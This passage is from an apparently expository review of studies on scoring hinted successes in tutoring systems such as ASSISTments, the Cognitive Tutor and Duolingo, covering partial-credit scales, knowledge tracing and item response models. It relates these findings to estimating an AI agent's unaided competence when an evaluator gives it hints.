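The invented solvers from earlier, who ask for a hint 20% of the time when they have the skill and 60% when they don't, show how large this effect can be. Suppose half of them have the skill and nobody learns from the hint. On the next problem, with no hint available, the solvers who asked succeed 38% of the time, because only a quarter of them have the skill. Those who didn't ask succeed 67% of the time. A logistic regression on these results gives a hint request a weight of −1.2. If a coin toss had decided who received the hint, both groups would succeed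 55% of the time and the weight would be zero.

The −1.2 weight is good for predicting what a student who asked for a hint will do next, but it doesn't measure the effect of the hint. An evaluator who applied such a weight from a tutor's records to imposed hints would penalise an agent for a request it never made. Adding an ability term such as θ solves only part of the problem. It accounts for students who are weaker overall, but not for most students' tendency to ask more often about the skills they lack.

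Goldin, Koedinger and Aleven (2013), in *Hints*, a paper in the proceedings of that year's Educational Data Mining conference, found another source of negative estimates. They studied 51 ninth-grade students who used a geometry tutor for five weeks. On their first attempt at a step, students asked for a hint only 5% of the time. But 70% of those who did ask then asked for another hint, while 25% gave a right answer and 5% a wrong one. A model that scores every hint request as a failure would see a 25% success rate after the first hint. Among the students who actually answered, five in six were right. (Over all attempts that followed a hint, Goldin and colleagues put the success rate at about half.)

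Their model therefore has three possible outcomes for each attempt: a right answer, a wrong answer or a hint request. It uses two equations:

- One predicts the log-odds of a right answer rather than a wrong one, which measures proficiency.
- The other predicts the log-odds of a hint request rather than a wrong answer, which measures the tendency to ask for help instead of risking an error.

Each equation applies its own weights to PFA's counts of past successes and failures. It also has separate terms for each student on first attempts, after each type of hint, and after one or two wrong answers.

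The strongly negative hint effects disappeared. On the log-odds scale, the 95% interval for the difference in proficiency from first attempts was −0.40 to 0.08 after hints that pointed out a feature of the problem, and −0.27 to 0.25 after hints that stated a principle. Proficiency after a bottom-out hint was higher than on first attempts, as expected. An estimate near zero may still mean that the hint helped considerably, because students who ask for one would probably have done worse than average without it. The estimate is not cleanly causal, though, because students also choose when to stop asking for hints and answer.

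The results also give some support to scoring a first hint request as an error. Among first attempts that weren't correct, the share that were hint requests had almost no correlation (0.01) with a student's proficiency. So whether a stuck student asks for a hint or guesses may depend more on habit than on knowledge. But with only 51 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

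The model was much less successful at prediction. It predicted the outcome correctly for 71% of attempts, compared with 65% for always predicting a right answer, and it identified only 13% of the wrong answers. It is therefore more useful for showing how hint estimates become distorted than for setting a precise discount.

### Grading the amount of help

Another alternative to marking each step as a success or failure is to record how much help it needed. In *Toward Improving Student Model Estimates through Assistance Scores*, Rachatasumrit and Koedinger (2021) defined a step's assistance score as the number of wrong attempts plus the number of hint requests. A student who gets the step right at once scores 0, and one who makes an error and asks for three hints scores 4. They capped the score at 5 because a few extreme values, including one of 140, would have distorted the results.

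Their model replaces the additive factors model's right-or-wrong outcome with these six levels. For each pair of neighbouring levels, it predicts the log-odds of the higher score rather than the lower one. It uses the same kinds of terms for student, skill and practice, and adds one for the level. This makes it a version of the partial credit model from item response theory.

The equations imply a rule for discounting help that is simple and convenient but hard to believe. If the other parameters are known, a student's estimated ability depends only on the total assistance score over the steps attempted. One hint on each of five steps lowers the estimate as much as five hints on one step and none on the other four. A vague reminder lowers it as much as a bottom-out hint or a wrong answer.

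In simulated data, where ability was the only student trait that affected how much help students needed, the graded model recovered the true parameters better than the additive factors model in almost every comparison. Rachatasumrit and Koedinger then tried both models on six real datasets of 52 to 318 students each, from courses in statistics, English, algebra and geometry.

The graded model predicted new students' errors better in five of the six datasets. New students have no ability estimates yet, so these predictions depend on the skill estimates. When the test set contained new problems for the same students, the graded model never predicted errors better and was sometimes clearly worse.

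Rachatasumrit and Koedinger checked how stable the estimates were by fitting each model to two halves of the data and correlating the results. The table gives the averages over the six datasets.

| Estimate | Graded model | Additive factors model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill easiness | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| Learning rate of the skill | 0.600 | 0.563 |
| Student ability | 0.495 | 0.784 |

The gains for skills were small, and the learning rates were more stable in only three of the six datasets. The loss for student ability was large and appeared in all six. Rachatasumrit and Koedinger suspect that the assistance score reflects habits such as clicking quickly through the hints, which differ between students for reasons unrelated to ability.

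That is a serious weakness when estimating what one student can do alone, but it may matter less for agents. If an evaluator gives hints in a fixed order until the agent succeeds, the agent doesn't choose when to ask, and the situation is closer to the simulated data. The graded score could also help estimate how hard the tasks are, even if the evaluator judges the agent only on its unaided attempts.

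### Newer logistic models and neural networks

PFA gives an old success the same weight as a recent one, and its counts grow without limit. If an agent without memory succeeds on half its runs, PFA with the weights from the earlier example would predict a 92% chance of success after ten successes and ten failures. Weights fitted to such agents would avoid this error, but an agent that succeeded 70% of the time would still tend to accumulate many more successes than failures, and the prediction would drift towards certainty.

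Galyardt and Goldin replaced the success count with a proportion of successes that gives more weight to recent attempts, and they gave older failures less weight. On 187,309 first attempts by 4,138 ASSISTments students, the best version used roughly a running average of the last two to five results, plus an indicator of whether the latest attempt had failed. It fitted the data better than both PFA and the additive factors model. For agents without memory, the order of the trials doesn't matter, so recent results should get no extra weight. A proportion is still better than a count because it stabilizes as the number of trials grows.

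Later models use more information about what the student has done. *Module 2* groups them with PFA under the name logistic knowledge tracing. *Assessing the Performance of Online Students* describes a model that uses the pattern of recent answers, the video segments a student watched or skipped, and which topics are prerequisites for others. The model also combines separate models for different parts of the course, such as the early and late stages of a student's history.

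The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher predicted chance of being right to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across four large datasets, the new model averaged 0.808, compared with 0.767 for the previous best logistic model. It also beat the leading neural networks of the time.

Plain PFA usually does worse than neural networks. Meng and colleagues compared it with Bayesian knowledge tracing and four neural models, including deep knowledge tracing, which uses a recurrent network to process a student's answers in order. The table shows AUC on four public datasets.

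| Dataset | Bayesian knowledge tracing | PFA | Deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments (US mathematics) | 0.567 | 0.709 | 0.750 |
| EdNet (Korean test preparation) | 0.571 | 0.623 | 0.628 |
| DBE-KT22 (Australian database course) | 0.514 | 0.711 | 0.772 |
| Junyi Academy (Taiwanese mathematics) | 0.508 | 0.672 | 0.701 |

AUC measures only how well a model ranks answers, but estimating unassisted competence requires accurate probabilities. Meng and colleagues also report log loss, which penalises inaccurate probabilities, and PFA's was worse than Bayesian knowledge tracing's on three of the four datasets. Before using PFA's output as an estimate of competence, an evaluator should check, for example, that the agent succeeds at about 60% of the tasks where PFA predicts a 60% chance of success.

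Neural networks also make it harder to tell how much a hinted success counted. In PFA, the discount is a ratio of two weights that anyone can read. According to *DIKT* (2026), the internal representations of neural models are difficult to connect to individual skills. One could still replace a hinted success with an unaided one in the input and see how the prediction changes, but the effect might be different for every student history.

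The simpler models also stay accurate for longer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) used five years of data to train models on one school year and test them on later ones. Bayesian knowledge tracing lost about 0.03 in AUC and PFA about 0.05, while a neural model that tracked individual exercises lost about 0.17. The neural model had 12.4 million parameters, compared with 1,208 for PFA, or about three per skill. A few hundred hinted runs of an agent are too few to fit even 1,208 parameters.

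## ASSISTments: partial credit from counts of hints and attempts

*The "Assistance" Model* (Wang and Heffernan, 2011) groups solved problems by how many hints and attempts the student used. For each group, it counts how often students got the next problem right on the first try without a hint. The resulting 12 percentages are the model's only parameters. When students in a group do better on the next problem, their assisted successes seem to deserve more credit.

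The data came from ASSISTments, a free online mathematics tutor developed at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. As in the Cognitive Tutor, students can ask for hints up to a bottom-out hint, and they must reach the right answer to finish a problem. At the time, students normally earned credit only if their first answer was right and they had used no hints. A typical assignment continues until the student has earned credit on three problems in a row.

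### The twelve cells

The data cover 17,776 problems that 200 eighth-grade students worked on in 2009. Each cell of the table shows how often students got the next problem right.

| Share of the available hints used | One attempt | Two to five attempts | Six or more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | 0.717 | 0.633 |
| Up to half | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.653 |
| More than half, but not all | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.541 |
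| All | 0.393 | 0.484 | 0.438 |

Students who used more help generally did worse on the next problem. Those who did worst had opened every hint and then made a single attempt, so they only had to copy the answer. Students who opened every hint but made two to five attempts did better, probably because many of them had tried the problem before asking for help.

Wang and Heffernan did not convert the table into a price, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a first-try success without hints earns a credit of 1, and copying the answer after opening every hint earns 0. A student who used up to half the hints and then needed only one attempt earns

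(0.645 − 0.393) / (0.738 − 0.393) ≈ 0.73

By the same arithmetic, a student who needed two to five attempts but no hints earns 0.94.

The credit for a hinted success depends on where we choose to set zero. If zero credit meant no chance of solving the next problem, the hinted success would earn 0.645 / 0.738 = 0.87. Another possible reference point is the average student, who got about 70% of next problems right (a figure implied by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average). Compared with that average, a first-try success is a reason to raise the estimate of a student's skill, while the hinted success is a reason to lower it. A credit of 0.73 therefore places the hinted success between two other results, but doesn't mean it provides 73% as much evidence of skill as a first-try success.

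The discount for help also varies between sets of students. Zhu (2014) rebuilt the table in *A Prediction Model Uses the Sequence of Attempts and Hints*, using two years of work by 66 ASSISTments students. Van Inwegen, Adjei and colleagues made a similar table in *An Analysis of the Impact of Action Order on Future Performance*, using about 400,000 problems and 14,000 students. Their groups differ slightly. The middle column of the next table shows students who asked for exactly one hint before their only attempt, and the column after it includes everyone who began with a hint and went on to see the answer.

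| Data | No hints, one attempt | Some hints, one attempt | Saw the answer | Credit for the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Heffernan | 0.738 | 0.645 | 0.393 | 0.73 |
| Zhu | 0.841 | 0.629 | 0.429 | 0.48 |
| Van Inwegen and colleagues | 0.816 | 0.708 | 0.340 | 0.77 |

Zhu's figure is unstable. He fitted the table six times, each time leaving out a different sixth of the students, and the same arithmetic on those six tables gives credits from 0.39 to 0.56. The figure from Van Inwegen and colleagues is based on much more data, including 1,958 problems in the middle group. In their data, the credit falls to 0.39 after two hints and to 0.15 after three or more, if none of the hints gave the answer.

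### How much the counts improve predictions

Wang and Heffernan tested the models on students whose data they had not used for fitting. The 12-cell table alone had an AUC of 0.612. Bayesian knowledge tracing, with 372 parameters, had an AUC of 0.733, and a weighted combination of it and the table reached 0.737. Adding the table to performance factors analysis raised its AUC from 0.700 to 0.718. Both gains were statistically reliable, but the gain for knowledge tracing is tiny. Combining knowledge tracing with performance factors analysis, without any extra information about hints, gave 0.740, but that gain was not statistically reliable.

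The table is limited because it uses only the previous problem and ignores which skill the problem tests. Help is also too rare to affect most predictions. *Improving Student Modeling Through Partial Credit and Problem Difficulty* (Ostrow, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) studied ten skills in ASSISTments and found that students began 95.5% of problems with an attempt and only 4.2% with a hint request.

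They also tested a set of partial-credit scores that the ASSISTments team had chosen using teachers' advice and its own sense of how students behave. As before, the last column of the table rescales next-problem success so that the top group gets 1 and the bottom group gets 0.

| Score chosen by hand | Main cases | Next problem right | Credit implied by next-problem success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Right first time, no hints | 0.805 | 1.00 |
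| 0.8 | Two attempts, no hints | 0.709 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | Three attempts and no hints, or one hint | 0.692 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | Several hints, but not the answer | 0.590 | 0.28 |
| 0 | Saw the answer, or made many attempts | 0.506 | 0.00 |

The chosen scores are surprisingly close to the implied ones. The exception, which the table leaves out, is the score of 0.6 for students who asked the tutor to break the problem into steps before trying it. They got only 37% of next problems right, a lower share than students who had seen the answer. There were only 940 such cases, but asking for the steps at the outset seems to have been a very bad sign. The hand-made scale predicted about as well as knowledge tracing by root mean squared error (0.4244 against 0.4240) but worse by AUC (0.631 against 0.662).

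Ostrow, Wang and Heffernan (2017), in *How Flexible Is Your Data?*, tested nearly the same scale. They divided students into a stronger and a weaker half based on earlier work, then asked how many students from each half a researcher would need to detect the difference from just three problems. In six ASSISTments skills, partial credit reduced that number by an average of 23% compared with right-or-wrong scoring. In the Cognitive Tutor, it reduced the number in five of six skills but raised it from 60 to 85 in the sixth. The overall gain there was not significant, so a scale that suits one tutor's hints may not suit another's.

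### A search over 441 pairs of penalties

Ostrow, Donnelly and Heffernan, in *Optimizing Partial Credit Algorithms to Predict Student Performance*, tried to let the data choose the scale. They took 866,862 problems that 20,206 students had worked on in 2012–13 and scored each one by a formula:

score = 1 − (attempt penalty × attempts) − (hint penalty × hints)

They set negative scores to 0. They tried each penalty from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which makes 21 × 21 = 441 pairs. For each pair, they grouped the problems by score and calculated how often students got the next problem right after a problem in each group. They used these rates to predict other students' answers.

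Penalties of 0.3 or less gave the best predictions. The size of the attempt penalty made a reliable difference, while the size of the hint penalty did not. All-or-nothing scoring, treated as a penalty of 1 for both hints and attempts, did poorly. But the differences were small, with root mean squared errors between 0.430 and 0.435 and AUCs between 0.626 and 0.655.

It isn't clear whether the ASSISTments scoring penalized the first attempt. In the worked example, a student who makes three attempts and uses one hint scores 0.75, with penalties of 0.05 per attempt and 0.1 per hint. That score includes a penalty for all three attempts, even the successful one, so a student who succeeded on the first try could not score 1.0 if attempts carried any penalty. But with both penalties at 0.1, the reported table lists 476,523 problems with a score of 1.0, so the first attempt must have gone unpenalized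 in practice. *Enhancing Personalization Within ASSISTments* (Donnelly, 2015) repeats both the example and the table without resolving the conflict.

The scores at the bottom of the scale are also odd. With the same penalties, 149,504 problems scored 0 and only 422 scored 0.1, although a student would need about ten hints and errors to lose all credit. One possible explanation is that students automatically lost all credit when they saw the answer, which happened on 146,742 problems in the full data. If so, the search never varied the penalty for the most revealing hint, which would help explain why the hint penalty seemed not to matter. Ostrow and colleagues suggest it seemed not to matter because students used fewer hints than attempts, and the number of hints varied less.

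The search is also weak evidence about how large the penalties should be, because the score is used only to sort students into groups. Among students who used no hints, penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 per extra attempt both separate those who made one, two or three attempts, so both penalties give the same predictions for these students. Large penalties predict poorly because they give almost everyone who had any trouble a score of zero, so a student who made one slip gets the same prediction as one who needed the answer. The result is a good reason to record how much help a student used, but it doesn't show that the penalty for a hint should be less than 0.3.

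The next-problem rates in each group are more useful for deciding how much to discount each hint or error. With both penalties at 0.1, the rates are 0.802 for a score of 1.0, 0.725 for 0.9, 0.662 for 0.8 and 0.599 for 0.7. They stay between 0.571 and 0.585 for scores from 0.6 down to 0.1, then fall to 0.467 at zero. With the same rescaling as before, the first hint or error lowers credit by about 0.23 and the next two by about 0.19 each. Further ones lower it by almost nothing until the student reaches the bottom group, so a fixed penalty per hint can't reproduce the pattern.

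### Attempt first or hint first

Counts of hints and attempts don't show the order in which they occurred. Suppose two students each use one hint and make one error before getting a problem right. The first tries alone, fails, and then succeeds with the hint. The second asks for the hint before trying, answers wrong, and then succeeds. The second student has shown less ability, because they made an error even with the hint.

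The invented solvers from the first section show how much this can matter. For the student who tries first, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.20, as before. For the student who asks first, the request has a ratio of 0.33, the hinted failure 0.125 and the final success 1.58, which multiply to 0.07. The odds that the second student has the skill are therefore only a third as high, if both started level. (This treats the attempts as independent and assumes that asking for help after an error carries no information.)

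Van Inwegen and colleagues found the same pattern in students' records. Students who answered wrong, took a hint and then answered right got the next problem right 71.3% of the time. When the hint came before the wrong answer, the figure was 62.4%. The second group had only 414 cases, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). Students who made one error and used no hint got the next problem right 73.2% of the time, only slightly more often than those who tried before taking a hint.

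The gap was wider when the student went on to see the answer. Students who attempted the problem first got 51% of next problems right, compared with 34% for those who started with a hint. Zhu found a similar gap among students who mixed hints with wrong answers, with 63% for those who began with an attempt and 46% for those who began with a hint, although the hint-first group had only 91 problems.

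Knowing the order of hints and attempts improves predictions very little overall, since few students begin with a hint. In the data from Van Inwegen and colleagues, a model that used order had an AUC of 0.715, against 0.714 for the Assistance Model. Zhu reports a much larger advantage, 0.679 against 0.580, but his model also used the skill that each problem tested, which the Assistance Model did not. When he combined each model with knowledge tracing, the advantage disappeared (0.681 with order and 0.682 without).

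### What next-problem success measures

Basing partial credit on how students do on the next problem has the advantage of replacing a teacher's opinion with an observed result. But students who do well on it may have known the material all along. Van Inwegen and colleagues grouped students by prior knowledge and looked at those who had opened the hint that gives the answer. On the next problem, 29% of the low group, 54% of the middle group and 76% of the high group answered correctly. The high group also did better than middle-group students who had stopped one hint short of the answer (65%). Credit based on hint counts gives high-group students who saw the answer the same low score as low-group students who saw it.

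The hint may also have taught the student something. In the invented example, a solver who succeeds after asking for a hint has a 44% chance of solving the next problem alone, if nobody learns from the hint. If the hint taught the skill to 30% of those who lacked it, that chance would be 58%. The hinted success would then seem to deserve more credit, although it would be no better evidence of what the solver could do before the hint.

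Students' habits of asking for hints push the discount in the other direction, making it too large. The discount is set using results on the next problem, where ASSISTments counted a hint request as a wrong answer. A student who could solve 80% of problems alone, but asks for a hint first on half of them out of caution, would appear to succeed on only 40%. Such students' successes with hints then look like evidence of weakness. To test whether hints should count as errors, Rachatasumrit and Koedinger suggest scoring the same data both ways and checking which gives more stable estimates across two halves of the data.

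Wang and Heffernan, like Zhu, used only problem sets in which the student eventually got three problems right in a row. Students who used many hints and never reached that point are missing, so the rates for heavy help are probably too high.

Most of these problems disappear if the evaluator imposes the hints, the agent has no memory, and the second task offers no hints. Detecting a difference as large as the one between 0.738 and 0.645 would still take about 390 pairs of tasks in each group, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. A discount estimated from one agent's results would also not apply to another, since stronger agents will do better on the second task whatever help they had on the first.

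### When hints cost marks

Penalizing hints can change who asks for help. Ostrow, Donnelly and Heffernan argue that all-or-nothing scoring made students afraid to use hints. Students used only about 19% of the hints available to them, but once they had got a problem wrong and had no marks left to lose, they went on to see the answer 56% of the time. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a student who has just made an error also needs more help. An experiment that varied the penalty would be better evidence. Students also have motives other than marks. Maniktala, Cody and colleagues (2020) cite research in which some students abused hints to finish sooner and others avoided help they needed.

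If students do respond to how much credit a hint loses them, a penalty estimated under one scoring rule may be wrong under another. When a hint lost them all credit, the few students who asked before trying had probably given up on solving the problem alone. If a hint lost them less, more students who could have solved it alone would ask, and a hinted success would be better evidence of skill. The penalty that best fits the old data would then be too harsh for the new data. An evaluator who tells an agent how much hints lower its score could have the same problem.

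ASSISTments has since adopted partial credit. According to ASSISTments' *Student Supports*, using a hint now reduces the score on a problem by 33%, while viewing the answer or a full explanation reduces it to zero. The 0.67 that remains after one hint is close to the 0.77 implied by the data from Van Inwegen and colleagues, but those data come from the period when using a hint reduced the score to zero.

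Other systems deduct very different amounts for hints, often to influence behaviour rather than to measure skill. Pearson's *Should I open hints?* advises students that a hint is usually worth opening if the penalty is small, such as 3%. Students who follow that advice will open hints they don't need, and when they do need a hint, such a small penalty hardly affects their score. *Usage of Hints on Coding-Based Summative Assessments* describes a software engineering exam in which students could reveal the answer to any question and still earn 20% of its points by pasting it into the right place in the code. The exam's designers wanted to keep one failure from spoiling later questions that built on it. That is a sensible aim for an exam, but a student who revealed every answer could score 20% without writing any of the code.

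## Duolingo: scoring ability when learners choose their hints

Duolingo, an online language course, shows learners the translation of any word in a sentence when they hover over it. Some learners check a word only when stuck and others check words all the time, so a score that deducts for hints may measure habit as well as knowledge. Bolsinova and colleagues tried to separate the two with item response theory. They wanted the best estimate of a learner's ability from a whole set of answers, whereas the ASSISTments researchers had judged a scale of credits by how well it predicted the next answer.

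### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

They started from the two-parameter logistic model, which describes each item by its difficulty, δ, and its discrimination, α:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − δ)))

θ is the person's ability, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Discrimination determines how steeply success rises with ability. If α is 2, a person one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a person one unit below it 12%. If α is 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so a right answer is hardly evidence of ability at all.

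*Measuring student learning with item response theory* (Lee, Palazzo and colleagues, 2008) analyzes online homework from an introductory physics course. After students had answered an item wrongly and used the tutoring, their second answers discriminated less well between strong and weak students than first answers did. Students who tried again without tutoring performed as if their skill had dropped by a full standard deviation, presumably because they had just shown that this item was hard for them. An evaluator who gives an agent a hint after a failed run should therefore compare the hinted run with a second unaided run at the same task, not with the agent's average.

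### Four outcomes and five scoring rules

If a tutor gives a hint after every wrong answer, the outcomes have an obvious order. A learner who answers correctly the first time scores 2, one who answers correctly after the hint scores 1, and one who is wrong both times scores 0. Standard graded models, including the partial credit model that Rachatasumrit and Koedinger adapted, can use these scores directly.

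With on-demand hints, hint use and accuracy vary separately, and the order of the four outcomes is open to argument. A learner who gets a sentence wrong alone might be weaker than one who gets it wrong after checking a word, or might be a stronger learner who was confident enough to try. Bolsinova and colleagues compared five sets of credits:

| Rule | Wrong alone | Wrong with a hint | Right with a hint | Right alone |
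|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hint makes an error less bad | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A hint makes an error worse | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| All errors are equal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Trying alone is better than taking a hint | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only unaided success counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The idea of penalising an error less when the learner used a hint comes from research on response times. Some tests give fast answers a larger reward when they are right and a larger penalty when they are wrong. Bolsinova and colleagues treated hints, like extra time, as a resource learners can use. The last row is the familiar no-credit rule.

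They fixed the credits in advance and compared how well each set fitted the data. They did not estimate the best credit for a hinted success, so the half credit under the equal-errors rule is an assumption that fitted well. Another value, such as 0.7 or 1.3 out of 2, might have fitted better.

### A second trait for taking hints

Before the main comparison, Bolsinova and colleagues explored data from English speakers learning Spanish. Learners who checked words in one sentence tended to check them in others, more than a model with ability alone could explain. They therefore gave each learner a second trait, η, for the tendency to use hints. Each of the four outcomes then has a weight:

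weight = exp(aαθ + bλη + δ)

Here a is the credit from the table, and b is 1 if the learner took a hint and 0 otherwise. λ is how strongly hint use on this sentence depends on the learner's general tendency. δ is now a constant for each outcome on this sentence, and zero for a wrong answer without a hint. The probability of an outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights.

The alternative is an item response tree, which splits the response into two steps. The learner first decides whether to take a hint, with a probability that depends on η. The learner then answers, and the probability of being right depends on ability. Each step has its own logistic model:

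log-odds of taking a hint = α₁η + β₁

log-odds of a right answer with a hint = α₂θ₁ + β₂

log-odds of a right answer without a hint = α₃θ₂ + β₃

If a learner takes a hint with probability 0.3 and then answers correctly with probability 0.8, the probability of a hinted success is 0.24. The tree doesn't need a scale of credits, and it allows ability with hints (θ₁) and ability without them (θ₂) to be different traits. Bolsinova and colleagues tried five versions. At one extreme, hints made no difference to the second step, and at the other, the abilities, slopes (α) and intercepts (β) all differed between hinted and unhinted attempts.

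### Which model fitted best

The main test used 3,845 Portuguese speakers learning English and 99 sentences to translate. The learners had all opened accounts between 9 November and 8 December 2015 and had got at least ten rows into the course. A learner who checked one word or more counted as having used a hint.

The model that combined the equal-errors rule with a trait for hint tendency had the best BIC and predicted held-out data best. The tree with two separate abilities had the best Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters less than BIC does. Bolsinova and colleagues preferred the equal-errors rule because selecting item response models by AIC often leads to ones that are too complex.

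The choice of rule is less certain than this suggests. In a talk titled *Modeling hint use and response accuracy in learning environments*, Bolsinova, Deonovic and colleagues (2018) analysed an earlier selection of data from the same course, with 3,250 learners and 58 sentences, and found that a different rule performed best. The next table shows how well some of the models predicted held-out data. Numbers closer to zero are better.

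| Model | Held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| A hint makes an error less bad, no hint trait | −13,142 |
| The same rule with a hint trait | −11,924 |
| A hint makes an error worse, with a hint trait | −11,933 |
| All errors are equal, with a hint trait | −11,922 |
| Trying alone is better than taking a hint, with a hint trait | −11,908 |
| Tree with one ability | −11,944 |
| Tree with two abilities | −11,942 |

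The rule that won in 2018 gives more credit for failing alone than for succeeding with a hint, while the rule that won in 2022 gives no credit for failing alone. But the four rules that included the hint trait differed in log-likelihood by at most 25, whereas adding the trait improved it by about 1,200. Together, the two analyses strongly support treating hint-taking as a separate trait, but they provide only weak evidence about how much credit a hinted success deserves.

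Ability and hint tendency were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.13 in the best model of 2022 and 0.05 in the 2018 analysis. More able learners were very slightly more inclined to take hints. Bolsinova and colleagues suggest that learners who took more hints may have learned more during the month, which would raise their average ability. Learners also differed far more in how readily they took hints than in ability, as Goldin and colleagues had found among geometry students. The average loading, which measures how strongly a trait affects the outcome, was 2.15 for hint tendency and 0.32 for ability.

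### Why counting hints as errors changes the estimates

Bolsinova and colleagues also estimated every learner's ability with two simpler models. One ignored hints and credited every correct answer. Its estimates were very close to those of the best model. The other counted every hinted answer as an error, and its estimates differed noticeably from the best model's for most learners, though not for those who never took hints.

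For example, suppose an average learner translates a made-up sentence correctly alone 60% of the time, correctly with a hint 25%, incorrectly alone 10% and incorrectly with a hint 5%. The table applies the equal-errors rule with the average loadings from the Duolingo data.

| Learner | Takes a hint | Right, with or without a hint | Right alone | Average credit out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30% | 85% | 60% | 1.45 |
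| Ability one standard deviation higher | 24% | 91% | 70% | 1.61 |
| Ability one standard deviation lower | 36% | 77% | 49% | 1.26 |
| Hint tendency one standard deviation higher | 79% | 84% | 18% | 1.02 |
| Hint tendency one standard deviation lower | 5% | 86% | 82% | 1.67 |

The share of right answers depends on ability and hardly at all on a learner's tendency to use hints. If hinted answers count as errors, the score depends mostly on that tendency, because hint habits varied so much on Duolingo. A learner of average ability who likes to check words then scores much lower than a weak learner who doesn't.

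The last column shows how the model discounts a hinted success. If the learner's hint tendency is already known from other sentences, an outcome raises the ability estimate when its credit is above the learner's average for that sentence and lowers it when below. A hinted success earns 1, so it lowers the estimate considerably for a learner who seldom takes hints and would average 1.67, but barely changes it for one who usually takes them and would average 1.02. This is sensible because a request for a hint is stronger evidence when the learner rarely makes one.

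Whether this estimate is appropriate depends on its purpose. Bolsinova and colleagues leave open whether ability should include success with guidance or only independent success. Both this estimate and a score that ignores hints give substantial credit to a learner who can translate a sentence only after checking its hardest word, so the closeness of the two doesn't by itself make the estimate a good measure of unassisted competence.

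### What a correlation of 0.69 allows

The tree with two abilities is more directly relevant to unassisted competence. Ability with hints and ability without them correlated at 0.69. If both are normally distributed, as the model assumes, learners who are one standard deviation above average with hints will on average be 0.69 standard deviations above average without them. About 95% of these learners will be between 0.7 standard deviations below average and 2.1 above without hints, and about one in six will be below average. If two learners are picked at random, the one who is better with hints will also be better without them about 74% of the time.

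That is how much one could infer from perfect knowledge of a learner's ability with hints, but hinted answers were a poor guide even to that ability. The average slope was 0.23 for answers with a hint and 0.68 for answers without one. The information in an answer grows with the square of the slope, so at equal success rates a hinted answer provides (0.23 / 0.68)² ≈ 11% as much information about ability with hints as an unaided answer provides about ability without them. For estimating ability without hints, that 11% must be multiplied by 0.48, which leaves about 5% of the information in an unaided answer. This rough figure applies to a sentence with average slopes. The slopes for hinted answers had a standard deviation of 0.37, larger than their average, so some sentences were much more informative, and on others the more able learners may have done no better than the rest.

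A correlation also doesn't measure how well learners perform overall. It could still be 0.69 if every learner's success rate fell sharply when the hints were removed. It helps predict who will do better alone, but judging whether someone can do a task alone at all requires knowing how far success falls without help. The figure also comes from people studying English on one app, so it may differ for AI agents.

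Treating the tree's second ability as unassisted competence is also a problem because learners chose which sentences to attempt alone. Suppose a learner can translate 60% of the sentences unaided and checks a word in each of the others. Nearly all of this learner's unaided answers will be right, so the learner will appear to know almost everything. The tree accounts for some learners taking more hints than others, but not for learners taking hints on the sentences they don't know. Similarly, the correlation between hint tendency and ability without hints was only 0.05, but it might well be negative if learners had to answer every sentence alone.

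The evidence for two separate abilities is also weak. In the 2018 analysis, modeling them separately improved the held-out log-likelihood by only about 2. Bolsinova and colleagues report a narrow interval around the 0.69, from 0.67 to 0.70, but it reflects only chance variation between learners, not uncertainty about the model.

### Other tasks and other kinds of help

Checking a word is a small and unusual form of help. The data don't show whether a learner checked one word or all of them, and checking all of them is close to getting a bottom-out hint, which gives the answer. The models also treat ability as constant, although the learners were beginners in their first month of study.

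*A Problem that Shouldn't be Skipped* (2025) applies a tree model to a different choice, whether to skip a problem. It uses data from 3,795 pupils and 386 items in an arithmetic game for primary school children, where pupils could click a question mark to see the answer and move on. To limit the effect of learning, the study includes only periods in which a pupil's ability rating stayed within one point of its average. Pupils who skipped more also made more errors on the items they attempted (correlation 0.41).

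That link between avoiding a problem and being weak is much stronger than the one on Duolingo. One likely reason is that a Duolingo learner who checks a word still has to translate the sentence, while a pupil who clicked the question mark skipped the whole problem. The game also took coins away for a wrong answer but not for a skip, which gave unsure pupils a reason to skip. But skipping was also partly habit, since some accurate pupils skipped long runs of items and then answered other runs almost perfectly. The study included only pupils who had skipped at least ten times, so the correlation might differ among pupils who rarely skip.

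In both datasets, help use was a better guide to an item's difficulty than to a person's ability. The arithmetic items pupils skipped most were also those they most often got wrong, with a correlation of nearly 0.8. On Duolingo, the sentences on which learners used more hints were harder to translate without a hint (−0.56) but not reliably harder with one (−0.10). This is consistent with Rachatasumrit and Koedinger's finding that counting assistance improved estimates for skills but not for students.

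The tree may also have the order of events wrong, because it places the decision to take help before any work on the answer. *A Problem that Shouldn’t be Skipped* raises the possibility that the two processes run in parallel and compete. A Duolingo learner could easily translate half a sentence, get stuck and only then check a word, so the decision to take a hint would depend on how the attempt was going.

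### Checks against outside measures

Bolsinova and colleagues had no independent measure of how well their learners knew English, and suggest comparing the different ability estimates with scores on a standardised language test. The closest later work concerns Revita, a system for practising Russian and Finnish. *Implicit assessment of language learning during practice as accurate as explicit testing* (Hou, Katinskaia and colleagues, 2024) estimated ability in Russian from practice exercises. It used item response theory, with points of grammar as the items. For example, a learner who asked for a hint about the perfect tense lost credit for that tense.

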